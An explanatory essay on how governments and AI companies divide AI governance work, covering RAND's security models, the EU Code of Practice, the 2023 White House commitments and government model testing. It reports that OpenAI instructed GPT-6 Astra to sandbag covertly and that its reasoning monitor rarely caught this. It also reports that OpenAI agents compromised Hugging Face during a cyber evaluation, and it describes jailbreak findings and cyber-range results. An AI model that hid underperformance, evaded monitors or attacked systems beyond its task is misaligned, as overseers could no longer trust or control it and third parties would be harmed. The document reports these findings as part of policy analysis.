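# How Governments and AI Companies Share the Work of AI Governance, and How Far Governments Depend on What Companies Tell Them

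## What do AI companies know that governments do not?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures pass laws and public agencies test some models, but the companies that build the models write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide when to release them. Officials therefore often have to base decisions on facts that only a company has. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other does not.

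The asymmetry matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. To train one, a company uses tens of thousands of specialised chips to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Laws tend to use it to identify frontier models because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Once a version of the model is working, the company conducts evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting outside its task.

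### From training plan to public use

Before training starts, the company knows the planned dates, the number of chips, the make-up of the data and roughly how capable it expects the model to be. Outsiders can see the buildings. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points out that satellite data can reveal gas turbines on the site or a connection to a nearby power plant. A picture of a data centre does not give the training computation, though, which is to a first approximation

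C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that speed that the run achieves and t the running time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters at the launch of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that it had used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas for the first and broadest stage of training, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported. That is a floor for N. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has no figure for computation. Without t the total stays wide open, since the same chips do four times as much arithmetic in four months as in one.

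A company also knows more about what its model can do, as much because it has better access as because it can test earlier. After release anyone can test the public version, but that version refuses many of the requests needed to test for dangerous skills. One of OpenAI's biology evaluations has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80% as the warning line. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones, so whether it crossed the line depends on how refusals are counted. For some of its more demanding tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests the public model would refuse and is never available to ordinary customers.

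A company can have all the test results and still not know what its model can do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance if the model attempted it. A government that received all of the company's scores would have the same doubt about what they show.

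Outsiders can test safeguards by attacking the finished product, and many do, but they cannot see which filters run behind it or which known weaknesses remain open. OpenAI published a good deal about Astra's safeguards, but described that text as a public summary of an internal report with further details, some of them potentially useful to attackers. The internal report informed the decision to launch. The security of the weights is even harder to judge from outside. OpenAI states that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and restricts access to them. Outsiders can only decide whether to believe this, because a successful theft may leave no public trace for a long time.

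Companies also know more than governments about internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that outsiders can learn about a public product from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and rivals' scrutiny. Internal use produces none of these, although the internal system may run with fewer safeguards and with permission to change code or start training runs. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

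The claim that internal use gives off no external signals is slightly too strong, because outsiders do learn of internal activity when it harms one of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But harm is a poor warning system, and even after it occurs, the company keeps the logs and knows the causes. OpenAI did not explain until 18 August, in its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools, a gap that nobody outside the company could have observed.

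After release, the company also sees how customers use the model. It can trace suspicious requests to an account and restrict or close it. But OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to cause harm. If the user spreads the steps over several companies' products, each company sees only steps that look harmless, and the police or an intelligence service may be the first to notice the crime.

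### What governments know and companies lack

Governments have knowledge that AI companies cannot buy. A government that has done weapons research has classified records of which steps in making a weapon most people fail at. Its intelligence services may know which foreign groups are trying to break into which firms, and how. Companies largely lack this information, which makes their evaluations worse. For example, OpenAI set provisional danger thresholds for three new tests of advanced biological skill using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with a statistical baseline as a further guide for one test. It admitted that setting them was difficult. Officials with access to weapons records might be able to say whether such a threshold is too high or too low, but they might be unable to explain why without disclosing a secret.

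Knowledge about security is also divided. National cyber agencies know about the attackers and AI companies know about the targets, and neither kind of knowledge is much use without the other. Belfield argues that these agencies could do more to deter and prevent espionage or sabotage if they knew about a large training run in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached that level. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

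The public had heard of Astra before the question of its cyber skill came up. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI* dates the model's solutions to ten long-open mathematical problems to 1 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) puts the announcement on a Sunday, which would be 2 August. OpenAI published computer-checkable proofs, so mathematicians could verify this capability without trusting the company. Cyber results can rarely be verified this way, because publishing a working attack would let other people use it.

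On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The post gave the company's judgement and the steps it was taking, including a pause in internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but no test scores or release date. There is little evidence of what the US government knew. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The official did not say when it did so or what details it gave. OpenAI's post described testing by government agencies in the future tense. Companies also lacked information. Axios reported that officials had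 briefed selected firms that same week on a new review process for advanced models, but the firms still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

On 18 August the public learned that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI disclosed the restart four days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), which formally placed Astra at the Critical level. The evidence by then included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While working through it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate trial, it took over a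 computer through a hardened browser.

OpenAI published fuller details in the system card on 3 September, the day the rollout began with a limited set of organisations. Some of these details qualify the earlier account. The first successful browser attack, after 29 hours, worked against a build that lacked some production security measures, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and OpenAI, to its credit, chose the more cautious reading. But outsiders could not discuss the discrepancy until the rollout had begun.

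OpenAI's post of 1 September called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most inclined to stay within the limits people set for it. The post did not mention that the model had become harder to monitor, which OpenAI disclosed two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026). On 9 September, when the model was already in use, the company added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

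The US government probably knew more about Astra than the public did, but nobody outside can say how much more. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. The voluntary framework for such reviews, which the White House does not plan to publish, can give officials access for up to 30 days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a "standard testing process" but declined to describe it when Forlini and other reporters pressed him. The launch on 3 September came 27 days after the first announcement on 7 August, so if government testing began only after that announcement, as its wording suggests, officials had less than the full 30 days before launch. None of these accounts gives the date officials received the model, which version they received,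 what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Slightly more is public about the British side. Before Astra's public release, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined how far people can monitor the model's reasoning, and OpenAI published the findings in the system card. The institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring. It had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra on longer tasks with tools, and made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

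### The case for sharing before and during training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models across the whole life of a system, "as appropriate, before and during training", and to give their home governments details that they could not make public. Belfield asks what this should mean in practice. He proposes that before a frontier run a company could share

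- the expected start and end dates of training
- the expected computation
- a description of the data, for example whether it includes biological sequences
- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a danger threshold
- the plan for monitoring the model during training
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing cluster
- the security measures, both physical and digital
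- the names of the internal and outside testers, with the time and resources they will have.

His first reason is that advance notice gives people time to prepare. An agency that knows when training will end can have its testers ready, and police, schools or cyber defenders can plan for what is coming instead of learning about it from a company's blog post. His second reason is that officials can check whether the company's figures are consistent. The length of training, the amount of computation and the amount of data should be in some proportion to each other and to the capability the company predicts, so officials have reason to question a figure that doesn't fit. Advance notice also helps hold the company to its plans, because anyone can later compare the testing it promised with the testing it did.

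The consistency check is the weakest of these. All the figures come from the same company, so the check is more likely to catch carelessness than a well-prepared falsehood. Scaling laws also relate computation and data to a model's general accuracy, which only loosely predicts a particular skill such as breaking into a browser. Belfield concedes that training brings surprises. Astra is a reason to take the words "and during" seriously, because the most important finding came from a few days of evaluations, and no forecast filed before training could have replaced it. OpenAI voluntarily published that finding within a day. It was slower to share news of its training runs, and the exact amount of computation is still not public.

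Sharing information has three drawbacks. The Seoul text addresses two of them by letting companies withhold from the public whatever would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. The third is the burden on staff, which Belfield raises on the companies' behalf. He replies that a firm planning such an expensive run already has all this information, and that writing it up costs a small fraction of the run. His reply is convincing for documents but less so for testing, where a company has to give outsiders working access to a dangerous model and help them keep it safe. On 7 August, OpenAI undertook to give its outside testers recommended security controls for that purpose.

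Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Rivals could use the dates to decide when to bring their own releases forward, and could infer much about costs from the amount of computation. Datasets are a commercial asset and, some critics allege, possible evidence in copyright suits, though the risk of a lawsuit is hardly a reason to withhold information from officials. Belfield would have companies tell the public only whether they consider their security sufficient, and show the measures themselves to their home government. This would answer most of the objection, provided the government can keep the information safe, since each additional copy could be stolen.

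The last item on the list may take the least effort. If OpenAI had announced before training which outside bodies would test Astra and for how many weeks, readers of the system card could have told whether UK AISI ran short of time because the schedule slipped or because the company had never planned to give it more.

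## How can the work be divided between governments and companies?

How much a government needs to learn from a company depends on which parts of the work it does itself. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, involves six tasks. Somebody has to

- set the goal, for example that no foreign intelligence service can steal the weights
- write the technical standard that turns the goal into requirements, such as limits on who can open the files
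- test whether a company meets the standard, perhaps by trying to break in
- certify the company, which means deciding formally that it has passed
- enforce the standard if the company fails
- pay for the work.

A legislature can set a goal with only a general idea of the danger, but writing a standard requires understanding how a company's systems work, and testing those systems requires access to them. Companies know more about their systems than governments do, and this matters much more for standards and tests than for goals. Governments therefore have a reason to leave the technical work to industry, even when they keep the power to punish.

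### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes four ways of dividing these tasks. It is about how to stop people from stealing, misusing or tampering with frontier models, which is a narrower subject than AI governance as a whole. The researchers studied seven American systems that push firms to adopt security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

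Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law giving regulatory powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. A five-member board, chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would set thresholds for training computation. In RAND's example, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would face the strictest rules. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP would have to meet baseline standards and undergo yearly audits, and those with models below 10²³ FLOP would have to register them and certify their own compliance.

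The baseline standards would specify both the security measures and how to carry them out. For the most powerful models, the regulator would add standards that specify only a result, such as preventing state-backed attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. The company would then decide how to achieve that result, which is the part of the work that takes the most inside knowledge, and write a plan for the regulator to judge.

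Companies would report serious security incidents within 72 hours and summarise smaller ones every quarter. They would also supply the computation figure that determines which rules apply to them, so even this regime initially depends on what companies report. But inspectors would visit and interview staff, testers from the National Security Agency or the government's cybersecurity agency would try to break in, and employees could report violations in confidence. A company's management controls none of these sources, and no other RAND model combines them all.

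A company that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the problem, for instance 30 days for a critical failure, and would face fines if it missed the deadline. RAND's illustrative fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a total of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. After that, the regulator could only threaten to publish the failure or to halt the company's training or deployment of frontier models. In the industries RAND studied, authorities used such sanctions sparingly and mostly relied on agreed correction plans.

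Under federal authorisation, the government would instead use its position as a customer. The White House budget office would set the policy, and procurement rules would require agencies to buy AI only from authorised developers. FedRAMP, which already clears cloud services for federal use, would run the scheme. It would set a level according to the data a model handles, from personnel records at the bottom to top-secret intelligence at the top. The developer would choose an accredited outside assessor, submit a security plan and, if it passed, receive an authorisation for a limited period, such as two years. It would have to report incidents and be reassessed after a major change to the model.

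This needs no new law, so it could start sooner. But a company can decline to sell to the government, or sell only for uses at the lowest level. The government also wants the models, which Mitch and colleagues expect would limit how much it could demand.

An industry consortium could leave more of the work to companies. Developers and security experts would sit on committees that write the standards, certify firms and accredit auditors, while government officials would attend without a vote. Companies could choose whether to join, but those that did would agree to obey the consortium's decisions. An independent auditor would examine each member. The consortium would publish the results in a register and could withdraw a member's certificate.

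In an industry-led consortium, the people who run AI systems would write the rules and could update them quickly. They might also find cheaper measures that work just as well, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. RAND fears that rules imposed by government could produce a "checklist mentality", in which firms do the minimum that an inspector will accept. But consortium members would decide how strict to be with themselves, and they might leave if the consortium was strict. In the industry-led cases that RAND studied, enforcement still relied on government powers. An AI consortium has no such powers, and if it publicly named a member that failed to meet its rules, others might leave.

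RAND's last model is self-regulation with closer government collaboration. Companies would choose their own security measures, and the government would help those that wanted it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards with industry. Other agencies would share intelligence on threats, help vet a company's staff and, at its request, attack its systems to find weaknesses.

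NIST's role matters for the other models too, because neither a regulator nor a consortium can enforce a standard that nobody has written. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures from an earlier RAND report with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several measures had no formal standard, including software that repeatedly tries to smuggle the weights out to test the defences. NIST works by consensus, which is slow, but it has begun publishing early drafts to speed up the process.

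The report rates government enforcement highest for security and likely compliance, followed by federal authorisation, the consortium and self-regulation. The burden on industry follows roughly the same order, from heaviest to lightest. Small firms have particular reason to worry about this burden, since many businesses with fewer than 50 employees already say that security rules keep them out of defence contracting. The ratings are informed judgements based on other industries, not measurements of AI companies.

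Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single approach. They argue that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and on whether market pressure is enough to make companies secure it. This is sensible, but companies hold much of the evidence about the danger, and a government that chooses self-regulation obtains the least of it. Such a government would find it hardest to notice that it had chosen too weak an approach, a problem the report does not resolve.

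### A partnership that builds the models

RAND's models all leave AI development to companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a project in which governments would take part. The United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and leading companies would pool money, chips and staff to train frontier models together. The proposal assumes that costs keep rising. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and that the computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run.

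Belfield compares the project with the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments get access and contracts according to what they contribute. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. People more often propose a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. He thinks this comparison is misleading because CERN's research has little military use and can include rival states.

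The project would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they invest more with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join.
5. The partnership shares some information with rival states, to reassure them that it is not hiding a training run.

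Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting its partners. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. He notes that no AI company in 2024 had reached level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Stopping determined states requires level 4 or 5, and RAND's scheme for federal authorisation would require level 5 for secret data. At that level, staff may have to accept intrusive background checks, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose staff and slow its research, so Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to adopt them unless the government requires their competitors to do the same.

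In the fourth phase, no law would force companies to join the partnership. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models, but one whose business is to compete at the frontier would have little real choice about joining.

The government would know much more, because the partners would have to tell each other much of what Belfield's later paper asks companies to disclose before training. But it would also acquire a stake in the models it has to judge. Belfield suggests that an international agency could oversee the project, and he wants strong scrutiny from Congress and the courts.

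Belfield ranks the allied project against a purely private and a purely national one on seven properties. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. He ranks it first on misuse partly because he thinks allies and companies could object or leave. Allies have this leverage, since Dutch and Taiwanese firms make equipment and chips that the project would need. An AI developer would have much less, because it would lose the chips if it left. He concedes that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further.

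### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union already divides the work through a form of co-regulation, in which law, here the EU's AI Act, sets the goals and industry helps to write or apply the detailed rules. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice.

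The Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs a code. Every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed this threshold but fall in the middle band of RAND's example. The Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe practical ways to fulfil the duties.

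#### Who wrote it

The AI Office selected independent experts from a pool of applicants to draft the code of practice, and appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives their number as 13. The process began online on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks. A wider consultation drew more than 430 responses, and member states followed the work through a committee, the AI Board.

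Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out. The AI Office justified the workshops by pointing out that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. The argument has some merit, because an expert who has never run a frontier model may not know which safeguards are feasible. But the workshops also gave companies a way to lobby that other participants lacked. The European Commission announced in *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers* that discussions would follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The AI Office promised all participants a high-level summary, so a civil society group could learn roughly what the companies had argued, but couldn't attribute any argument to a particular company.

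#### How the text changed

The experts produced three drafts before the final text. The first, in November 2024, drew on the consultation and the providers' workshop. The second followed on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* says the chairs concentrated on clarifying the text, adding essential details and making the requirements more proportionate, for example to the size of the provider. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, had a simpler structure and refined commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission's descriptions are too general to show whose comments led to which changes.

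When the chairs released the third draft, they warned in a letter that they would need more time for consultation and discussion. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the letter. The final Code was due in May but appeared on 10 July, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. That was 23 days before the Act's rules for these models began to apply. Companies had longer before they risked a penalty. According to Portugal Global, enforcement starts one year after the rules began to apply for new models, in August 2026, and two years after for models already on the market.

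#### Who signed and who refused

The Commission and the AI Board accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that signs and follows it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The French law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), describes this arrangement as a presumption of compliance, but the Commission says only that signatories can show they comply by adhering to the Code.

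An earlier copy of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A later copy lists 21, with eight names removed and one added. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. None of the eight is a large developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two major Chinese developers, are on neither list.

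xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. According to UGGC Avocats, Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, and the Commission had promised stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Refusing did not change Meta's legal duties, so in this respect the Code is stronger than RAND's consortium, whose rules don't bind companies that stay out.

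Meta did agree to sign a separate voluntary code under the Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission published the code in June 2026 (Mondaq, *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling*, 2026), and Meta announced its decision the following month. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presented this as a continuation of the company's own labelling policy, which dates from February 2024. Companies may find it easier to sign rules that resemble what they already do, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much a code has changed their behaviour.

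Companies have kept a role since the Code came into use. Its signatories have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office can use the task force to learn how companies interpret the rules, and companies can use it to argue for the interpretations they prefer.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Before the EU had its Code, the United States tried an arrangement that was not backed by legislation. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

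The companies made eight commitments, which were to last until regulation covered the same issues. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The White House set these goals in a three-page document and left nearly everything else to the companies, with no mechanism for checking whether they kept their commitments.

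Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether companies had kept their commitments. They turned 30 short extracts from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. Two researchers scored every case independently, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed in 363 cases (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, since it is hard to say when a company has done enough to "protect children".

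The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that already worked in this way may have been more willing to join the Forum and the commitments, so these scores do not show that either caused the difference.

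The average is probably too high, because eight companies earned all four points for labelling sound and images although they make no models that produce either. This added 13 percentage points to each of their scores. The average for protecting model weights is very low, but its exact value is uncertain. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets zero in the introduction and full marks in the table.

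The average for information sharing was also 53%, but this conceals large differences between its four parts:

| Question about information sharing | Companies that scored, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Has the company joined a forum for sharing information or standards? | 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does it belong to a forum that shares information about risks? | 7 |
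| Does it share non-public information with government? | 2 |

All 16 companies got the first point because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Their score shows that these agreements existed, but it doesn't measure how much information the government received. Meta claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit under this heading for information that was already public.

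The 14 companies without this point may still have told officials something in confidence. A low score means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies may have had good reasons to keep quiet about security or what they had told a government. Even so, after more than a year the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept a promise to inform the government. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, fit the business of each company and include regular public reports on what the company has done. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it adds outside audits.

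### The models compared

In the table, "pays" covers the cost of meeting the rules and checking that they are met. For the allied partnership, it also covers the cost of building the models.

| Model | Sets the goal | Writes the technical standard | Tests and certifies | Enforces | Pays | Information required | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (RAND) | Congress | The regulator, drawing on NIST | Government inspectors and testers; the regulator approves | The regulator | Companies for compliance, taxpayers for inspection | Training computation, security plans, incidents, quarterly risk reports | Fines, public naming, a halt to training or deployment |
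| Federal authorisation (RAND) | White House budget office | FedRAMP | Accredited assessors test; FedRAMP authorises | FedRAMP | Companies for compliance, taxpayers for FedRAMP | Security plan, results of security scans, incidents | It cannot supply models to federal agencies |
| Industry consortium (RAND) | Member companies | A consortium committee | Independent auditors test; the consortium certifies | The consortium | Member companies | Model registration, self-assessment, incidents | It has no certificate; a member that breaks the rules can lose its certificate |
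| Self-regulation with collaboration (RAND) | Each company | NIST with industry, for voluntary use | Companies, with government testers on request; nobody certifies | Nobody | Companies, with taxpayers funding the help | Whatever a company chooses to share | It goes without government help |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US government, after consulting partners | The partnership | The partnership, perhaps under an international agency | The US government, mainly through access to chips | Governments, companies and investors | Dates, computation and data of each training run | It loses access to the newest chips |
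| EU Code of Practice | EU legislators | Independent experts, after comments from companies and others | Companies test; the AI Office assesses compliance | The AI Office | Companies for compliance, taxpayers for supervision | Model documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | The law still applies, and it must prove compliance another way |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies | Nobody | Companies, with outside testers; nobody certifies | Nobody | Companies | Public reports on models; sharing with government left vague | No legal penalty |

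## What do governments learn from testing models under voluntary agreements?

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point for sharing information with the US government because they had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Both agreements date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST, that doesn't include any results.

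UK AISI also tests models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It has published several of its evaluations in detail, so most public evidence about the value of such testing comes from the UK.

### How a test by agreement works

To begin a test, the company gives the agency's staff access to a version of its model, usually before release. CAISI's agreements also cover assessments after release, which are easier to arrange but come too late to influence the launch.

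The version of a model that staff need depends on what they want to find out. To judge the safeguards, they need the version customers would use, with the safeguards in place. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safety rules generally, not just for one request. By December 2025 they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

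To judge what a model can do, government testers need to test it without its safeguards. Refusals would otherwise hide some of its capabilities, as they may have done in OpenAI's biology test of Astra. A criminal who stole the model's weights or found a jailbreak could use those capabilities without being refused. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and UK AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, which detect and block requests for help with hacking.

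CAISI's staff run the American tests, and evaluators from other parts of government may join them. Those evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. In a typical British cyber test, staff give the model a goal and a set of tools and let it work alone over many steps. They repeat the task because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time.

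The American agreements also provide for tests in classified environments, though NIST does not describe such a test. Officials presumably want these tests so that they can compare a model's answers with secret weapons records that companies lack. The company might then receive a warning that it can't check, whereas usually it is the government that can't check what the company says.

Governments share their findings with the company, which can use them to fix weaknesses. NIST calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the purpose is to find and fix vulnerabilities before a model is widely used. The company may also publish the findings, as OpenAI did when it included UK AISI's work on monitoring in Astra's system card.

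The agency cannot make a company act on what it finds. Because companies take part voluntarily, they can decline to submit a model, give testers too little time, or release the model against the testers' advice. The agency can warn ministers and publish its findings, but publishing is delicate because, if the findings embarrass a company, the agency will still need that company's consent to test its next model.

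The US government has other ways to stop some releases. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It did so using export controls, according to a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Export controls restrict foreigners' access, so they are a poor substitute for a power to withhold a model from everyone when it does badly in a test.

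### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

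Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the success rate is uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because it also counts progress made in failed attempts.

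The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

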